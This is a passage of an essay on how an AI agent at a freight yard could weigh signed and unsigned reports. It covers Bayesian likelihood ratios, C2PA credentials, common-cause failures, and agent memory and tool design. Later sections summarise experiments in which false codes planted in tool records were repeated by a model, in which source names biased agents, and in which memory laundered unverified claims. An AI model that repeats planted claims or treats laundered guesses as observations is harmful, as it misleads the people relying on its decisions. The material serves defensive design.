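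Inside the yard, g can already be very high. Suppose the gate camera has signed 499 of its last 500 messages, and the network between the camera and the agent removes no signatures. If an unsigned message then claims to come from the camera, the ratio for its being genuine is about 0.002. The agent should suspect a fault, an impostor or somebody removing signatures on purpose. The message might still be true, but the agent can no longer use the camera's record as a reason to believe it.

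### When silence is bad news

In 1981, Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, separately published the central economic argument about when to distrust silence. Suppose the sellers of used forklifts know the condition of their machines, which ranges evenly from 0 to 100. Each can prove the condition with a free certificate or stay silent, but cannot fake a certificate. If all the sellers stayed silent, buyers would assume a condition of 50, so every seller with a better machine would show a certificate. The machines without certificates would then average 25, which gives sellers of machines above 25 a reason to disclose too. This continues until only the worst machine has no certificate, so buyers are right to assume that a seller who stays silent has a machine in the worst condition.

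If signing were free and possible for everyone, the same would happen with photographs. Honest photographers would sign, g would approach 100% and an unsigned picture would probably be a fake. IPTC, the publishers' body, hopes in its *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials* (2026) that the absence of credentials will one day be enough to indicate that content might not be trustworthy. It also explains that credentials are removable by design, because many tools have legitimate reasons to remove metadata. As long as those tools do so, an unsigned photograph may have lost its credentials after it was signed, like a forklift whose certificate fell off on the way to the sale.

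The argument weakens quickly when some people cannot disclose. Suppose half the forklift sellers have no access to an inspector, whatever the condition of their machines. Sellers with access disclose only if their machine scores above about 41, because that is the average condition of all the silent machines. Silence is still mildly bad news, but a buyer who assumed the worst would be wrong about most of the silent machines.

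Signing also costs money. Sony charges $24.99 a year for a licence, and its free plan covers one verification report a month. A publisher that wants to attach its identity pays hundreds to low thousands of dollars or euros a year for a certificate, according to IPTC, and most of the expense is in changing the newsroom's systems. Someone who expects little benefit from being believed may reasonably decide not to sign.

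Others leave evidence unsigned because disclosure is dangerous. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* quotes an election specialist who tested the technology on an observation mission and warned of "persecution through metadata" that can identify a phone and its owner. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* retells a scenario about a film-maker whose distributors require C2PA-enabled software. By default, the software attaches her account details to every file she exports, and she has never opened the advanced settings panel where she could turn this off. If she understood the risk, she might export her most important footage without a credential.

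Finally, a forklift certificate proves the quality that buyers care about, but a forger who stages a scene can still get a valid signature. If forgers learned to get half their fakes signed, f would rise to 50%, and even with g at 90%, the ratio for a missing signature would be 0.2 instead of 0.1.

### Witnesses without signing devices

WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, fears that these exceptions will affect the people who most need to be believed. In *Tomorrow's Great Digital Divide* (2025), it predicts a permanent split between content with verifiable provenance and content without it, since old recordings will remain and many people cannot or will not use the tools. People could then trust one journalist's picture over another's because of the equipment used, and courts could dismiss evidence of abuses because it lacks cryptographic metadata. In an earlier opinion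 article in The Hill, the organisation compared an ordinary person in a besieged city with a journalist on a state-sponsored channel, whose reporting may be unreliable however well its provenance is documented.

WITNESS is not opposed to signing. Gregory (2026) recalls in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that he and his colleagues there began building capture tools about fifteen years ago, after people dismissed real footage from places such as Syria as false. Signing gives witnesses a way to answer that accusation.

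The companies reply that signing doesn't have to expose anyone. According to Lynch and Hanna, each key on a Pixel 10 signs exactly one picture, so nobody can link two pictures by their keys. Google's certificate authority checks the phone and the app without learning who the user is. Apple puts the same signature on every developed Reference Image and doesn't rely on location for verification, and Gregory praises Apple for not tying trust in an image to identity. These measures largely answer the worry about anonymity for people who own such a phone and send the file unchanged. They don't help people with older phones. WITNESS also worries that governments could require personal information in the credential.

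Simple arithmetic illustrates part of WITNESS's concern. Suppose 90% of genuine pictures worldwide arrive signed, but only 2% of those from the besieged city do. An agent that used the worldwide figure would apply a ratio of 0.10 to an unsigned picture from the city, instead of the correct 0.98/0.995, or about 0.98. It would understate the odds that the picture is genuine by a factor of almost ten. It could make the same mistake with a driver's photograph of a damaged container taken on a ten-year-old phone.

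A forger can also claim to have an old phone. If neither an honest driver with such a phone nor a forger pretending to have one would send a signature, the agent can't use the missing signature to tell them apart. It has to ask for a second picture from another angle or send someone to look at the container.

### A valid credential on a picture marked as synthetic

Sometimes a picture has two marks that contradict each other. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) describes one such case, called an Integrity Clash, in which a file has a valid Content Credential that presents it as a person's work, while an invisible watermark in the pixels identifies it as AI-generated. Each mark passes its own check, and the researchers knew of no deployed system that compared the two.

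The researchers generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL and embedded a 256-bit watermark with Meta's Pixel Seal. They gave one set of copies an honest credential, which named the AI model and stated that the image was synthetic. Another set got a misleading credential that recorded only an edit in "PhotoEditor/2.0" and omitted the source-type field. C2PA's rules permit the omission, so the researchers did not need to break any cryptography. They also made one set with only the watermark and one with neither mark. To imitate ordinary handling, they compressed, cropped or took simulated screenshots of other watermarked copies before attaching the misleading credential. This gave seven sets of 500, or 3,500 images.

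The Content Authenticity Initiative's verification site described a test image as AI-generated when it carried the honest credential and as human-edited when it carried the misleading one. The site warned only that it did not recognise the issuer, because the researchers had made their own certificate. Their proposed audit checks both the credential and the watermark, and reports a clash when a valid credential doesn't disclose AI but the detector recovers more than 75% of the watermark's bits. The audit classified all 3,500 images correctly. Even after cropping or a simulated screenshot, the detector recovered at least 90% of the bits. An unmarked image matches about half the bits by chance, and if the bits behave like coin flips, 75% is eight standard deviations above that average.

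The researchers chose a robust watermark and knew which one to look for, which makes the perfect score less impressive. They included no genuine photographs with camera credentials, where a false alarm would do the most harm. They also wrote the misleading credentials themselves, so the experiment shows that the standard allows such files but not how often commercial editing programs produce them. An agent that required signers to be on C2PA's trust list would have trusted none of the credentials in the test.

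The audit checks the AI disclosure only after finding a watermark, so it would misclassify an honestly labelled AI image without a watermark as "authenticated content". An agent should check the disclosure first.

| Credential | AI watermark | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, discloses AI generation | Found or not | Does not use the picture as evidence of the scene |
| Valid, states camera capture | Not found | Runs the remaining checks and weighs it as signed |
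| Valid, gives no origin | Not found | Treats the origin as unknown |
| Valid, does not disclose AI | Found | Records a conflict and asks for the original file |
| None | Found | Treats the picture as probably synthetic or AI-edited |
| None | Not found | Weighs it as unsigned, with the ratio for that sender and channel |

Following the third row protects the agent even when it has no watermark detector. The misleading credential in the experiment contained no statement that a camera had taken the picture. If the agent needs a photograph, it can require that statement and treat the picture's origin as unknown when the statement is missing. This matters because each detector finds only certain watermarks, and neither OpenAI's nor Google's detector was open to the public when The Washington Post ran its test. Nemecek and colleagues also cite a survey in which only 38% of AI image generators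 had adequate watermarking, so finding no watermark is weak evidence that a picture wasn't AI-generated.

The agent should not assume that the watermark is right whenever the two marks disagree. Researchers have transplanted watermarks from one image to another, so a real photograph can acquire one. The gatekeeper might also have innocently brightened a dark picture of the gate with an AI tool, which added a watermark, and then exported it from a program that recorded only "edited". The agent can ask him for the original camera file and compare the gate in the two versions. Until he replies, it should give the picture a ratio of 1 and decide about the truck from the latch switch and the driver's report.

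## Combining signed and unsigned reports into one degree of belief

Before it sends the truck, the agent has to combine what the latch switch, the driver and the cameras report into one degree of belief that the gate is open. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, does this with likelihood ratios. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that the gate is open divided by the probability that it is closed. A probability of 10%, for example, is odds of 1/9. If the sources make their mistakes independently,

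odds after the reports = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

where the ratio for each report is

L = P(report | open) / P(report | closed)

A signature raises this ratio mainly by lowering the bottom of the fraction.

### How a signed report comes to be false

No yard has measured the chances below, and every probability in the gate example is illustrative. Suppose the gate is closed. The camera or its software misreads it as open with a chance of 0.008. Someone stages a false scene with a chance of 0.003, deceives the signer or steals its key with a chance of 0.002, and breaks the root of trust with a chance of 0.001. Adding these gives the chance of a false signed "open":

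0.008 + 0.003 + 0.002 + 0.001 = 0.014

The sum double-counts the rare cases where two of these events happen at once, but the exact figure is 0.0139, so the error is harmless.

The sum leaves out the chance that an attacker forges a signature by brute force or luck. Designers often aim to keep that chance below 2<sup>-128</sup>, or about three in 10<sup>39</sup>. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, show that other faults can be far more likely. They studied a test that cryptographic software uses to check whether a number is prime. Each round detects a non-prime at least three times in four, so 64 rounds reduce the error to at most 2<sup>-128</sup>. But a cosmic ray can flip a bit in the program's code so that it accepts every number. For a program that stays in ordinary memory for a month, they put the chance of this at 2.6 × 10<sup>-13</sup>, which is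 more than 2<sup>80</sup> times the test's error. Error-correcting memory removes most of this risk.

The program that checks the agent's signatures could have the same kind of fault. Even that probability is negligible compared with 0.014, so the agent can leave both the fault and the forgery out of the sum.

A very small calculated chance also depends on the calculation being right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this for an event X and an argument A about how likely it is:

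P(X) = P(X | A is sound) · P(A is sound) + P(X | A is flawed) · P(A is flawed)

Suppose an argument puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it is, the overall chance is about one in a million. Similarly, a vendor who quotes 2<sup>-128</sup> gives only the chance of failure if the argument behind that figure is sound, but the agent needs the chance that anything has gone wrong between the gate and the message.

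### One signed report against three unsigned ones

Let every source, signed or unsigned, say "open" with a probability of 0.95 when the gate is open. When it is closed, a signed source says "open" with a probability of 0.014 and an unsigned source with a probability of 0.20. The ratios are

signed: 0.95 / 0.014 ≈ 68

unsigned: 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75

The gate is usually closed at this hour, so the agent starts with a 10% probability that it is open. One signed "open" raises the odds from 1/9 to about 7.5, a probability of 88%. One unsigned "open" would instead raise them to about 0.53, or 35%. Three independent unsigned reports have a combined ratio of 4.75³, or about 107, and take the agent to 92%, higher than the signed report alone would.

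The unsigned reports also lose less value if the agent has been too trusting. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning in forensics, compares one very strong piece of evidence with ten weak, independent pieces that together are equally strong. Doubt about whether a source is telling the truth greatly reduces the value of the strong piece but has little effect on the weak ones. At the gate, if the agent adds 0.01 to every false-report chance, the signed report's ratio falls from 68 to 40, while the combined ratio of the three unsigned reports falls only from 107 to 93.

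The figure of 107 requires three sources that err separately, though, and three texts from unknown numbers may all come from one person.

### When one fault makes every source agree

Suppose that n sources share a component, such as a root of trust, and that with chance c it fails in a way that makes them all say "open" whether or not the gate is open. With chance 1 − c the component works and the sources err independently. Each then says "open" with probability p if the gate is open and q if it is closed. The probability that all n say "open" is (1 − c)pⁿ + c for an open gate and (1 − c)qⁿ + c for a closed one, so the ratio for their agreement is

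L = [(1 − c)pⁿ + c] / [(1 − c)qⁿ + c]

L can never exceed 1/c, however many sources agree, because the numerator is at most 1 and the denominator is at least c.

For the signed cameras, let c, the chance of a broken root, be 0.001. The chances of the other routes add up to q = 0.013, and p is still 0.95.

| Signed sources that say "open" | Ratio if they shared nothing | Ratio with a shared root |
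|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 68 |
| 2 | about 4,600 | about 770 |
| 3 | about 310,000 | about 860 |
| 4 | about 21 million | about 810 |
| 10 | over 10<sup>18</sup> | about 600 |

The third camera adds very little, and the fourth slightly lowers the ratio. Each working camera has a 5% chance of missing an open gate, so unanimous reports from many cameras become a sign that something has made them agree.

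This formula simplifies a model by Gunn and colleagues, who found a much stronger effect in police line-ups. They assumed that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They also assumed that in 1% of line-ups, some flaw leads witnesses to pick the suspect 90% of the time, regardless of guilt. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, confidence in the suspect's guilt peaks below 95%, after three unanimous witnesses. They relate this to a rule of ancient Jewish law under which a defendant went free if all the judges voted to condemn him.

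The limit of 1/c matters more to the agent than the slight decline after the third camera. Suppose two cameras with a shared root have reported "open" and the agent can get one more report. An ordinary unsigned report that shares nothing with the cameras is then a better choice than a third camera on the same root. The third camera would raise the ratio from 770 to 860, while the unsigned report would multiply it by 4.75, to about 3,700.

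Unsigned reports can also share a fault, usually more easily than signed ones. Suppose half of the 0.20 chance of a false unsigned report comes from a single forger who would send all the texts, so that c is 0.10. Three "open" texts then have a ratio of about 8.6 instead of 107, and the agent's belief rises only to 49%.

Sometimes c is so high that extra sources are almost useless. *Perception of the Environment* (Drasar, 2022), a chapter on software agents that defend computer networks, describes an intruder who hijacks the basic functions that every program uses to query a machine. However many software probes an agent adds, they all call the hijacked functions and report that nothing is wrong, so only indirect evidence can reveal the intruder.

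### Common causes and varied evidence

Engineers face the same problem with backup equipment. If each of three pumps fails once in 100 demands and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million. One maintenance mistake can disable all of them, however. The simplest correction that NRC, the American nuclear regulator, describes in its handbook for risk analysts is the beta-factor model. It divides a component's total failure probability Q into an independent part and a shared part:

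Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

Here β is the share of failures that affect the whole group at once. If β is 5%, the three pumps fail together about once in 2,000 demands instead of once in a million.

In the gate example, β is 0.001/0.014, or about 7%. The broken root causes only one in 14 of a single camera's false reports, but 86% of the cases in which two cameras are wrong together. An owner who looked only at individual errors would spend money on better image recognition and leave the main cause of joint errors in place.

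The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause disables every component in the group. NRC mostly uses a more detailed model with separate numbers for failures of exactly two components, exactly three, and so on. If four of a yard's six sensors depend on one processor maker, an agent would need a similar model, or could treat the four as one group and the other two as another. The handbook also lists what can link components, including their environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance. Components with different designs can still fail together. At the Sequoyah nuclear plant in 1998, the packing failed in both the motor-driven and the turbine-driven pumps of one system. Fog could similarly disable two cameras from different makers.

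Nuclear engineers still count such failures among the important contributors to risk, according to *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They can estimate the numbers they need from years of recorded breakdowns, but the owner of a freight yard has no comparable record of broken roots of trust and has to choose c by judgment.

Philosophers have asked a related question, which is whether agreement between different kinds of evidence always supports a claim better than repeated evidence of one kind. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments*, found that it doesn't. In their model an instrument is perfectly reliable with probability r. Otherwise it answers at random and says yes with probability a, whatever the truth. They compared two positive reports from one instrument with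 one report each from two instruments. The two instruments give more support only if

1 − 2(1 − a)(1 − r) > 0

At the gate, this means that each instrument must be more likely than not to report "open" when the gate is open. The condition fails if r is 0.2 and a is 0.1. Two reports from one instrument then have a ratio of 26, while one report from each of two instruments gives a combined ratio of only 12. The repetition suggests that the instrument works, because one that gave random reports would rarely report "open" twice in a row.

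This exception matters little at the freight yard. The sources there report "open" 95% of the time when the gate is open, so the condition holds easily. A deceived camera also reports whatever the attacker wants each time, rather than reporting at random. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, modelled unreliable sources as biased in this way and found that varied evidence regained its advantage, at least when fully independent sources were compared with fully dependent ones. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) objects that in both models an unreliable instrument gives no relevant information. Most real sensors are between fully reliable and uninformative, like a camera that works well except at dusk.

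### Why the false-report chance rises with the stakes

Unlike a pump failure, an attack happens when someone chooses. Of the 0.014 chance of a false signed report, 0.008 is ordinary sensor error and 0.006 comes from attacks. Suppose that 0.006 is an average over all the occasions in a year when the gate was closed, and that thieves attack only on the one occasion in 50 when a valuable load is due. On those occasions the chance of an attack is 50 × 0.006, or 0.30, and the chance of a false report is about 0.31, compared with 0.008 on the other 49.

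The average is still 0.014, but that figure is wrong for any given day. A signed "open" has a likelihood ratio of about 119 on an ordinary day and about 3 on the day of the theft, when the valuable load is due. Starting from a 10% prior, the agent should be 93% sure on the ordinary day and only 26% sure on the day of the theft. An agent that used the average would be 88% sure on both days, which is far too confident for the day when a mistake would do the most harm.

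Gunn and colleagues make the same point about testing whether a number is prime. If an adversary supplies the number, the tester has to assume that the adversary picked a composite that the test is likely to mistake for a prime, so an error rate averaged over random numbers no longer applies.

The agent therefore needs a false-report chance with two parts,

q(V) = q<sub>error</sub> + q<sub>attack</sub>(V)

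where V is what an attacker would gain from deceiving it. The agent can estimate q<sub>error</sub> from its log. The log says little about q<sub>attack</sub> at high stakes, because most entries come from days when nobody had a reason to attack, so the owner has to set it deliberately. The chance of a shared failure should rise as well, since breaking a root of trust takes effort that a thief is more likely to spend on a large prize. If c rises to 0.01, any number of signed reports with that root has a ratio of at most 100, which can take the agent from 10% to no more than 92%.

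Both signed and unsigned reports become less reliable as the stakes rise, but unsigned ones probably do so sooner because they are easier to fake. A signed report can therefore remain stronger evidence than an unsigned one and still be too weak to act on.

### Strict priority, extra weight and no special standing compared

To compare the three policies, the agent also needs a ratio for reports that contradict the camera. Suppose each source always answers either "open" or "closed". An unsigned source then says "closed" with probability 0.80 when the gate is closed and 0.05 when it is open, so each unsigned "closed" multiplies the odds that the gate is closed by 16. This ratio is higher than the 4.75 for an unsigned "open" because these sources rarely say "closed" when the gate is open.

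The table starts from a 10% prior and represents "no special standing" in its crudest form, as a vote in which every report counts equally. In the last row, a rival who wants to delay the yard's trucks may have sent all ten texts, with c = 0.03.

| Reports | Strict priority | Extra weight | Equal votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed "open" alone | Open | 88% open | Open |
| Signed "open", one unsigned "closed" | Open | 32% open | Tie |
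| Signed "open", two independent unsigned "closed" | Open | 3% open | Closed |
| Signed "open", ten "closed" texts that one rival may have sent | Open | 63% open | Closed |

Strict priority does badly in the third row because two people who saw the closed gate themselves cannot change the agent's mind. The problem with equal votes, shown in the fourth row, is that anyone with a phone can decide the result by sending more texts. Extra weight handles both cases because it depends on who could have produced the messages.

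The better version of "no special standing" judges each source by its record, so the agent still has to check who sent each message. Once the agent allows for impostors, this method becomes the same as giving signed reports extra weight.

Psychologists study similar rules as models of human choice. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) describes three standard ones. "Take the best" follows the most reliable cue that distinguishes the options and ignores the rest, as strict priority does. "Tallying" counts every cue equally, and "weighted additive" adds up all the cues according to their reliability. Şimşek, in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, gives a condition under which following the top cue always leads to the same choice as weighing them all. For cues with two possible values, each weight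 must be greater than the sum of all the weights below it:

w₁ > w₂ + w₃ + … + wₖ

and likewise for w₂ and those below it. In Bayes' rule the weights are the logarithms of the ratios, so the signed report's ratio must exceed the product of the ratios against it. At the gate, 68 is greater than 16 but less than 16 × 16. The messages as a whole therefore still favour "open" after one independent contradiction, but not after two.

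Strict priority can look better in practice than this condition suggests. Şimşek compared the rules on 51 real datasets, on subjects from medicine to sports. Relying on the first cue that distinguished two options was typically 96% as accurate as weighing all the cues, and practically as accurate when every cue had only two values. But nobody was tampering with the top cue in those datasets, and an attacker who learns that the agent always believes the camera will try to tamper with the camera.

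*Robust priors for regularized regression* (2020) points out that both simple rules also ignore how cues vary together, judging each cue only by how well it predicts the outcome. Neither rule would adjust for two cameras sharing a root. In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love (2017) found that models between the simple rules and full weighing did better than either extreme in all their simulations, and concluded that it is better to give information less weight than to ignore it. Their simulations had no attackers either, but the conclusion is even more useful for an agent that faces them, because the evidence that strict priority discards may be the only evidence that a scene is false.

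The case for strict priority is strongest when the unsigned messages are easy to fake. However many unsigned "closed" messages arrive, their combined ratio cannot exceed 1/c, where c is the chance that one forger sent them all. If c is more than about 1.5%, this limit is below 68 and the signed report outweighs them all. An agent that hears only from one camera and a public inbox would lose little by following strict priority. But the yard's agent also gets readings from a latch switch and a weighbridge, which a stranger cannot imitate by sending texts.

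Strict priority is also easy to audit, and nobody has to defend an invented figure such as 0.014. But believing the signed report against any amount of contrary evidence amounts to giving it an unlimited ratio, which is even harder to defend. Moderate errors in the agent's estimates also do limited damage. If the chance of a false report is actually 0.028, twice what the agent assumed, the agent should be 79% sure after a signed "open" instead of 88%. Weighing also gives an answer when two signed reports contradict each other, whereas strict priority needs another rule.

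The remaining advantage of a fixed rule is that it is hard to argue a model out of following it. A language model that decides for itself how to weigh evidence might read a fluent message explaining that the camera has been unreliable all week, and lower the camera's ratio to 2. Tegmark and Omohundro want secure hardware that would check signatures and proofs before permitting a physical action. Such hardware could enforce the rule "do not send a truck without a signed report from the gate camera", but the agent would still have to decide how far to believe the report.

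An owner can get most of the same protection without strict priority by keeping the ratios in a table that the model can read but not edit, and having ordinary software multiply them. The message calling the camera unreliable would then be one more unsigned report, and would not change the camera's ratio unless someone with authority over the table checked the complaint.

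## Keeping provenance status intact inside a language-model agent

Keeping the likelihood ratios in a locked table protects the arithmetic, but a language model still does much of the agent's other work. It interprets the gatekeeper's "all clear at the north end" as "gate open", writes notes for later, and proposes which truck to send. The signature-checking software produces an exact result, such as "hash matches, signature valid, signer on the yard's list, revocation unknown". If the model sees only "verified", it may treat the gate as certainly open, ignore the word, or treat the report as reliable because the camera's brand is familiar.

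*Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) compares how far models revise a probability when the prompt presents the same information as something "learned" or as something "someone said". Attributing the information to someone made the revisions smaller, which is reasonable, but also made more of them go in the wrong direction. Unless the speaker usually lies, hearsay should move an agent's estimate in the same direction as a learned fact would, but less far.

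### Tool records and plain text

Agents get much of their evidence through tools, which are programs a model can call. The results come back in a special kind of message, separate from ordinary text. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) raises a concern about agents that write an unchecked guess into memory. Days later, the memory tool returns the guess with a record number and a timestamp, so it looks like the result of a lookup.

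Bronder tested part of this problem on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Each conversation named a made-up item and asked for its colour code. The model could answer AMBER, ORCHID or SABLE, or abstain if it had too little information. In the trials below, Bronder planted a false code in one message and counted how often the model repeated it.

| Where the false code appeared | 9 August | 13 August | 14 August |
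|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 of 24 | – | – |
| Earlier statement by the assistant | 0 of 22 | 0 of 24 | – |
| Tool record | 14 of 24 | 7 of 24 | 57 of 60 |
| Tool record labelled "unchecked" | 15 of 24 | – | – |
| Plain text announced in advance | – | – | 60 of 60 |

The replication on 13 August confirmed that a tool record had more effect than an earlier statement by the assistant, but the rate for tool records had halved in four days, and Bronder could not establish why. On 14 August he made the comparison fairer by telling the model in advance to inspect two records, then putting one in a tool result and the other in plain text in the same message. Plain text now worked as well as a tool record, so the special message type was not necessary. The tool record may have done better in the earlier trials simply because the model had been instructed to retrieve it, while nothing directed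 the model to the assistant's statement.

The label "unchecked" did not clearly help. The model adopted the false code about as often with the label as without it, but when the planted code was correct, it gave that code in only 3 of 12 trials with the label, compared with 11 of 12 without. The labelled version also added nine other fields and changed their order, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the word. Still, an owner who adds a warning to every unsigned report cannot assume the model will reject only the false ones.

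In a separate run, the model could call a reliable checking tool before answering. It did so in all 144 trials and made no errors, although 96 trials contained a false code. This run also changed other parts of the instructions, and its checks were free and always right, which is rare at a freight yard. Still, the result suggests that an owner may gain more from giving the agent a way to check than from improving the labels.

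These results come from one model and one artificial task. The model also had no evidence that the planted code was false, so repeating it may have been a sensible way to follow the instructions. An agent that reads about a real gate has other evidence to compare with what it reads.

### Preferences among named sources

A model may also respond to the name on a report. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, ICLR, 2026) tested this on twelve models. In one task, a model saw two news stories with the same meaning, attributed to different outlets, and was asked which had higher journalistic standards. A model that judged only the content would have chosen each outlet about half the time, but the larger models consistently favoured some outlets.

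Some of these preferences were sensible. When choosing between research papers, the models picked the one attributed to the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time on health but only 19% on computer vision. Others depended on how the prompt identified the source. GPT-4.1-Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name and 53% under its handle on X. Khan and colleagues warn that impostors could exploit such inconsistencies. An agent should therefore identify the gate camera by its key and never by a familiar name in the message.

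The researchers also used real coverage of 3,855 events, with one article on each event from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Swapping the outlets' names between the articles noticeably changed which ones the models selected. Telling the models not to favour any source did little to reduce the preference and sometimes strengthened it.

Most of those models were small and are now old, but the effect persists in newer ones. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, gave twelve agents 4,822 requests for products, hotels or research papers and let them search the web. To isolate the effect of the source, they compared items that met the same requirements and showed each one at every position in the results. Every agent favoured some websites and avoided others.

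They then compared pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other. When the agent selected only one item, it typically chose the worse one 68% of the time if that item came from a favoured site and the better one came from a disfavoured site. With the sites reversed, it chose the worse item 2% of the time. In another test, Song and colleagues kept the text of two equally good items fixed and swapped the website names. An item's selection rate was 2.5 to 64.7 percentage points higher under the favoured name, depending on the agent and the type of request.

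Training can create such a preference. The researchers trained three models on pairs of products with invented shop names, and one shop had the better product in 80% of the pairs. Afterwards the models chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time even when both products were equally good. No preference appeared when each shop had the better product half the time in training. A model trained on a yard's records, in which signed reports were nearly always right, could similarly learn to rely on the signature instead of examining the report. It would then follow something close to strict priority, even though nobody chose that rule.

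Instructions helped only when they gave the model a different assumption. The model's choices barely changed when it was told that a website had no bearing on the price. When told that the disfavoured shop was usually cheap, it chose the favoured shop's item less often, by 7 to 23 points, but that instruction would be misleading if the disfavoured shop was expensive. An instruction such as "a signature does not prove that a report is true" may therefore have little effect. Hiding the names weakened the preferences, so the yard's software could remove brand names that the model doesn't need.

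*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that thirteen models broadly agreed on which kinds of source were credible, but that repeating a claim from less credible sources could reverse their preference for the more credible ones. Additional training reduced this bias by up to 79.2%. Without that training, the models behave much as they would under the equal-votes policy.

### Semantic laundering

*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) describes a design error that would have the same effect in any model. Semantic laundering occurs when a weakly supported claim passes through a trusted interface, such as a tool call, and comes out with a stronger status although nobody has learned anything new. The paper defines a claim's warrant, or justification, as the observations behind it and the rules of inference that connect them to the claim. A step strengthens the warrant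 only if it adds an observation or an independently established rule, and passing through a tool adds neither.

Suppose the yard's agent guesses from the time of day that the gate is open and asks a tool called "gate expert" to confirm. The tool sends the question to another language model, which cannot see the gate and replies "open". If the agent's software files every tool result as an observation, it treats this reply like a reading from the latch switch. Signing the reply would not help, because neither model has checked the gate.

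The error can be large even when the original claim has some support. One unsigned text that reads "open", with a likelihood ratio of 4.75, raises the agent's confidence from 10% to 35%. If the agent later retrieves its own note of that text and counts it as a second report, its confidence rises to 71%. Counting another model's restatement as a third report would raise it to 92%, the level three independent reports would justify.

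Romanchuk and Bondar propose labelling each tool as an observer (such as a sensor or a database), a computation (such as a sorting program), or a generator (such as a language model). The agent would never accept a generator's output as an observation. They argue that a more capable model would not solve the problem, because the software would still treat guesses and observations alike.

This argument is conceptual rather than experimental, and the proposed rule is too strict in one respect. A vision model that interprets a picture of the gate is a generator, but its answer depends on the state of the gate and the owner can measure its error rate, so it can have a likelihood ratio well above 1. The "gate expert" would reply "open" equally often whether the gate was open or closed, so its ratio is 1. The labels also need to apply to individual records, because a memory store that looks like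 a database may contain both camera readings and the agent's own guesses.

### How memory loses the status

Agents have to shorten what they remember. Hu (2026) found in *Silence Is Endorsement* that ordinary summarising and memory compression often drop a claim's "unverified" status. Hu recommended storing that status as structured data tied to the claim.

According to *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026), this happens because developers tune memory systems to save space while keeping the answer, and hedges, attributions and dates are not part of the answer. It cites earlier work in which 55% of memory entries drawn from conversational hearsay lost their standing, against 7% of those drawn from business email. This is a problem for a yard where most unsigned reports are text messages, because the gatekeeper's "I think I left it open" could easily become "north gate open".

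The shortened note can then mislead the agent. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) found that agents responded to how confidently a stored note was phrased, regardless of where it came from. Keeping the original wording does not fully solve this, because a liar can phrase a false claim confidently from the start. The paper recommends that no decision depend on a single memory.

### Storing the status outside the model's text

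One option is to have the model label its own claims. In experiments reported in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), Claude supplied the requested labels in about 92% of responses, GPT-4 in about 88%, and open-weight models in about 85%. Those labels may still be wrong. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can fabricate a source in its text, and recommends structured data that software can check independently.

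The agent should therefore verify each message in ordinary code before the model reads it. The code runs the six checks and writes the results into fields that the model can read but not change. It also writes the description of those results that the model sees, such as "signed by the gate camera, revocation not checked", which is more precise than "verified".

The code then stores a separate record for every claim. A message that reports the state of the gate and the length of the queue needs two records, because the two claims may have different sources. When the model writes its own note, the code records which entries the model used.

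| Field | Entry 201 | Entry 202 | Entry 203 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | North gate open at 14:02 | Truck 12 is loaded | Truck 12 can leave by the north gate |
| Written by | Gate camera | Driver | Language model |
| Signature on the evidence | Valid | None | None |
| Revocation | Unknown | Not applicable | Unknown |
| Use until | 14:12 | 15:00 | 14:12 |
| Depends on | – | – | 201 and 202 |

Entry 203 inherits the weakest value in each field, so it counts as unsigned, its revocation status is unknown and it expires at 14:12.

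This rule suits conclusions that require all of their supporting entries. If the camera and the gatekeeper both report that the gate is open, the agent should keep the reports as separate entries and let the software multiply their likelihood ratios. Merging them into one unsigned note would discard the extra weight of the camera's signature. The inherited status also doesn't give the probability that a conclusion is true. If a plan depends on five independent claims that are each 95% likely, the chance that all five are true is only 77%.

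Because most evidence is unsigned, most of the agent's notes will be unsigned too. The agent can still follow the links in the last row back to the signed reports. Before any high-stakes action, it should do this, repeat the revocation and freshness checks, and request a new reading if an entry has expired. The code should start these checks itself because a model might skip a check that takes time, although Claude Opus 5 always used Bronder's checking tool. If the code cannot match a note to its source, it can follow *FACTWASH* (2026) by marking the note "uncheckable" and never counting it as a pass.

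### MemLineage and authenticated context

Two designs from 2026 put parts of this into practice. In *Memlineage*, Ouyang and Hou (2026) present a memory system that signs every entry, adds it to a log where later changes can be detected, and records which earlier entries, called parents, influenced it. They built it mainly to defend against outsiders who hide instructions in documents an agent reads, but it can track the origin of a false gate report in the same way.

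Each entry p has a risk label from 0 for trusted to 3 for external. The system also assigns a weight w(p, c) between 0 and 1 for how strongly p influenced a new entry c. The new entry takes the riskiest label among its strong parents:

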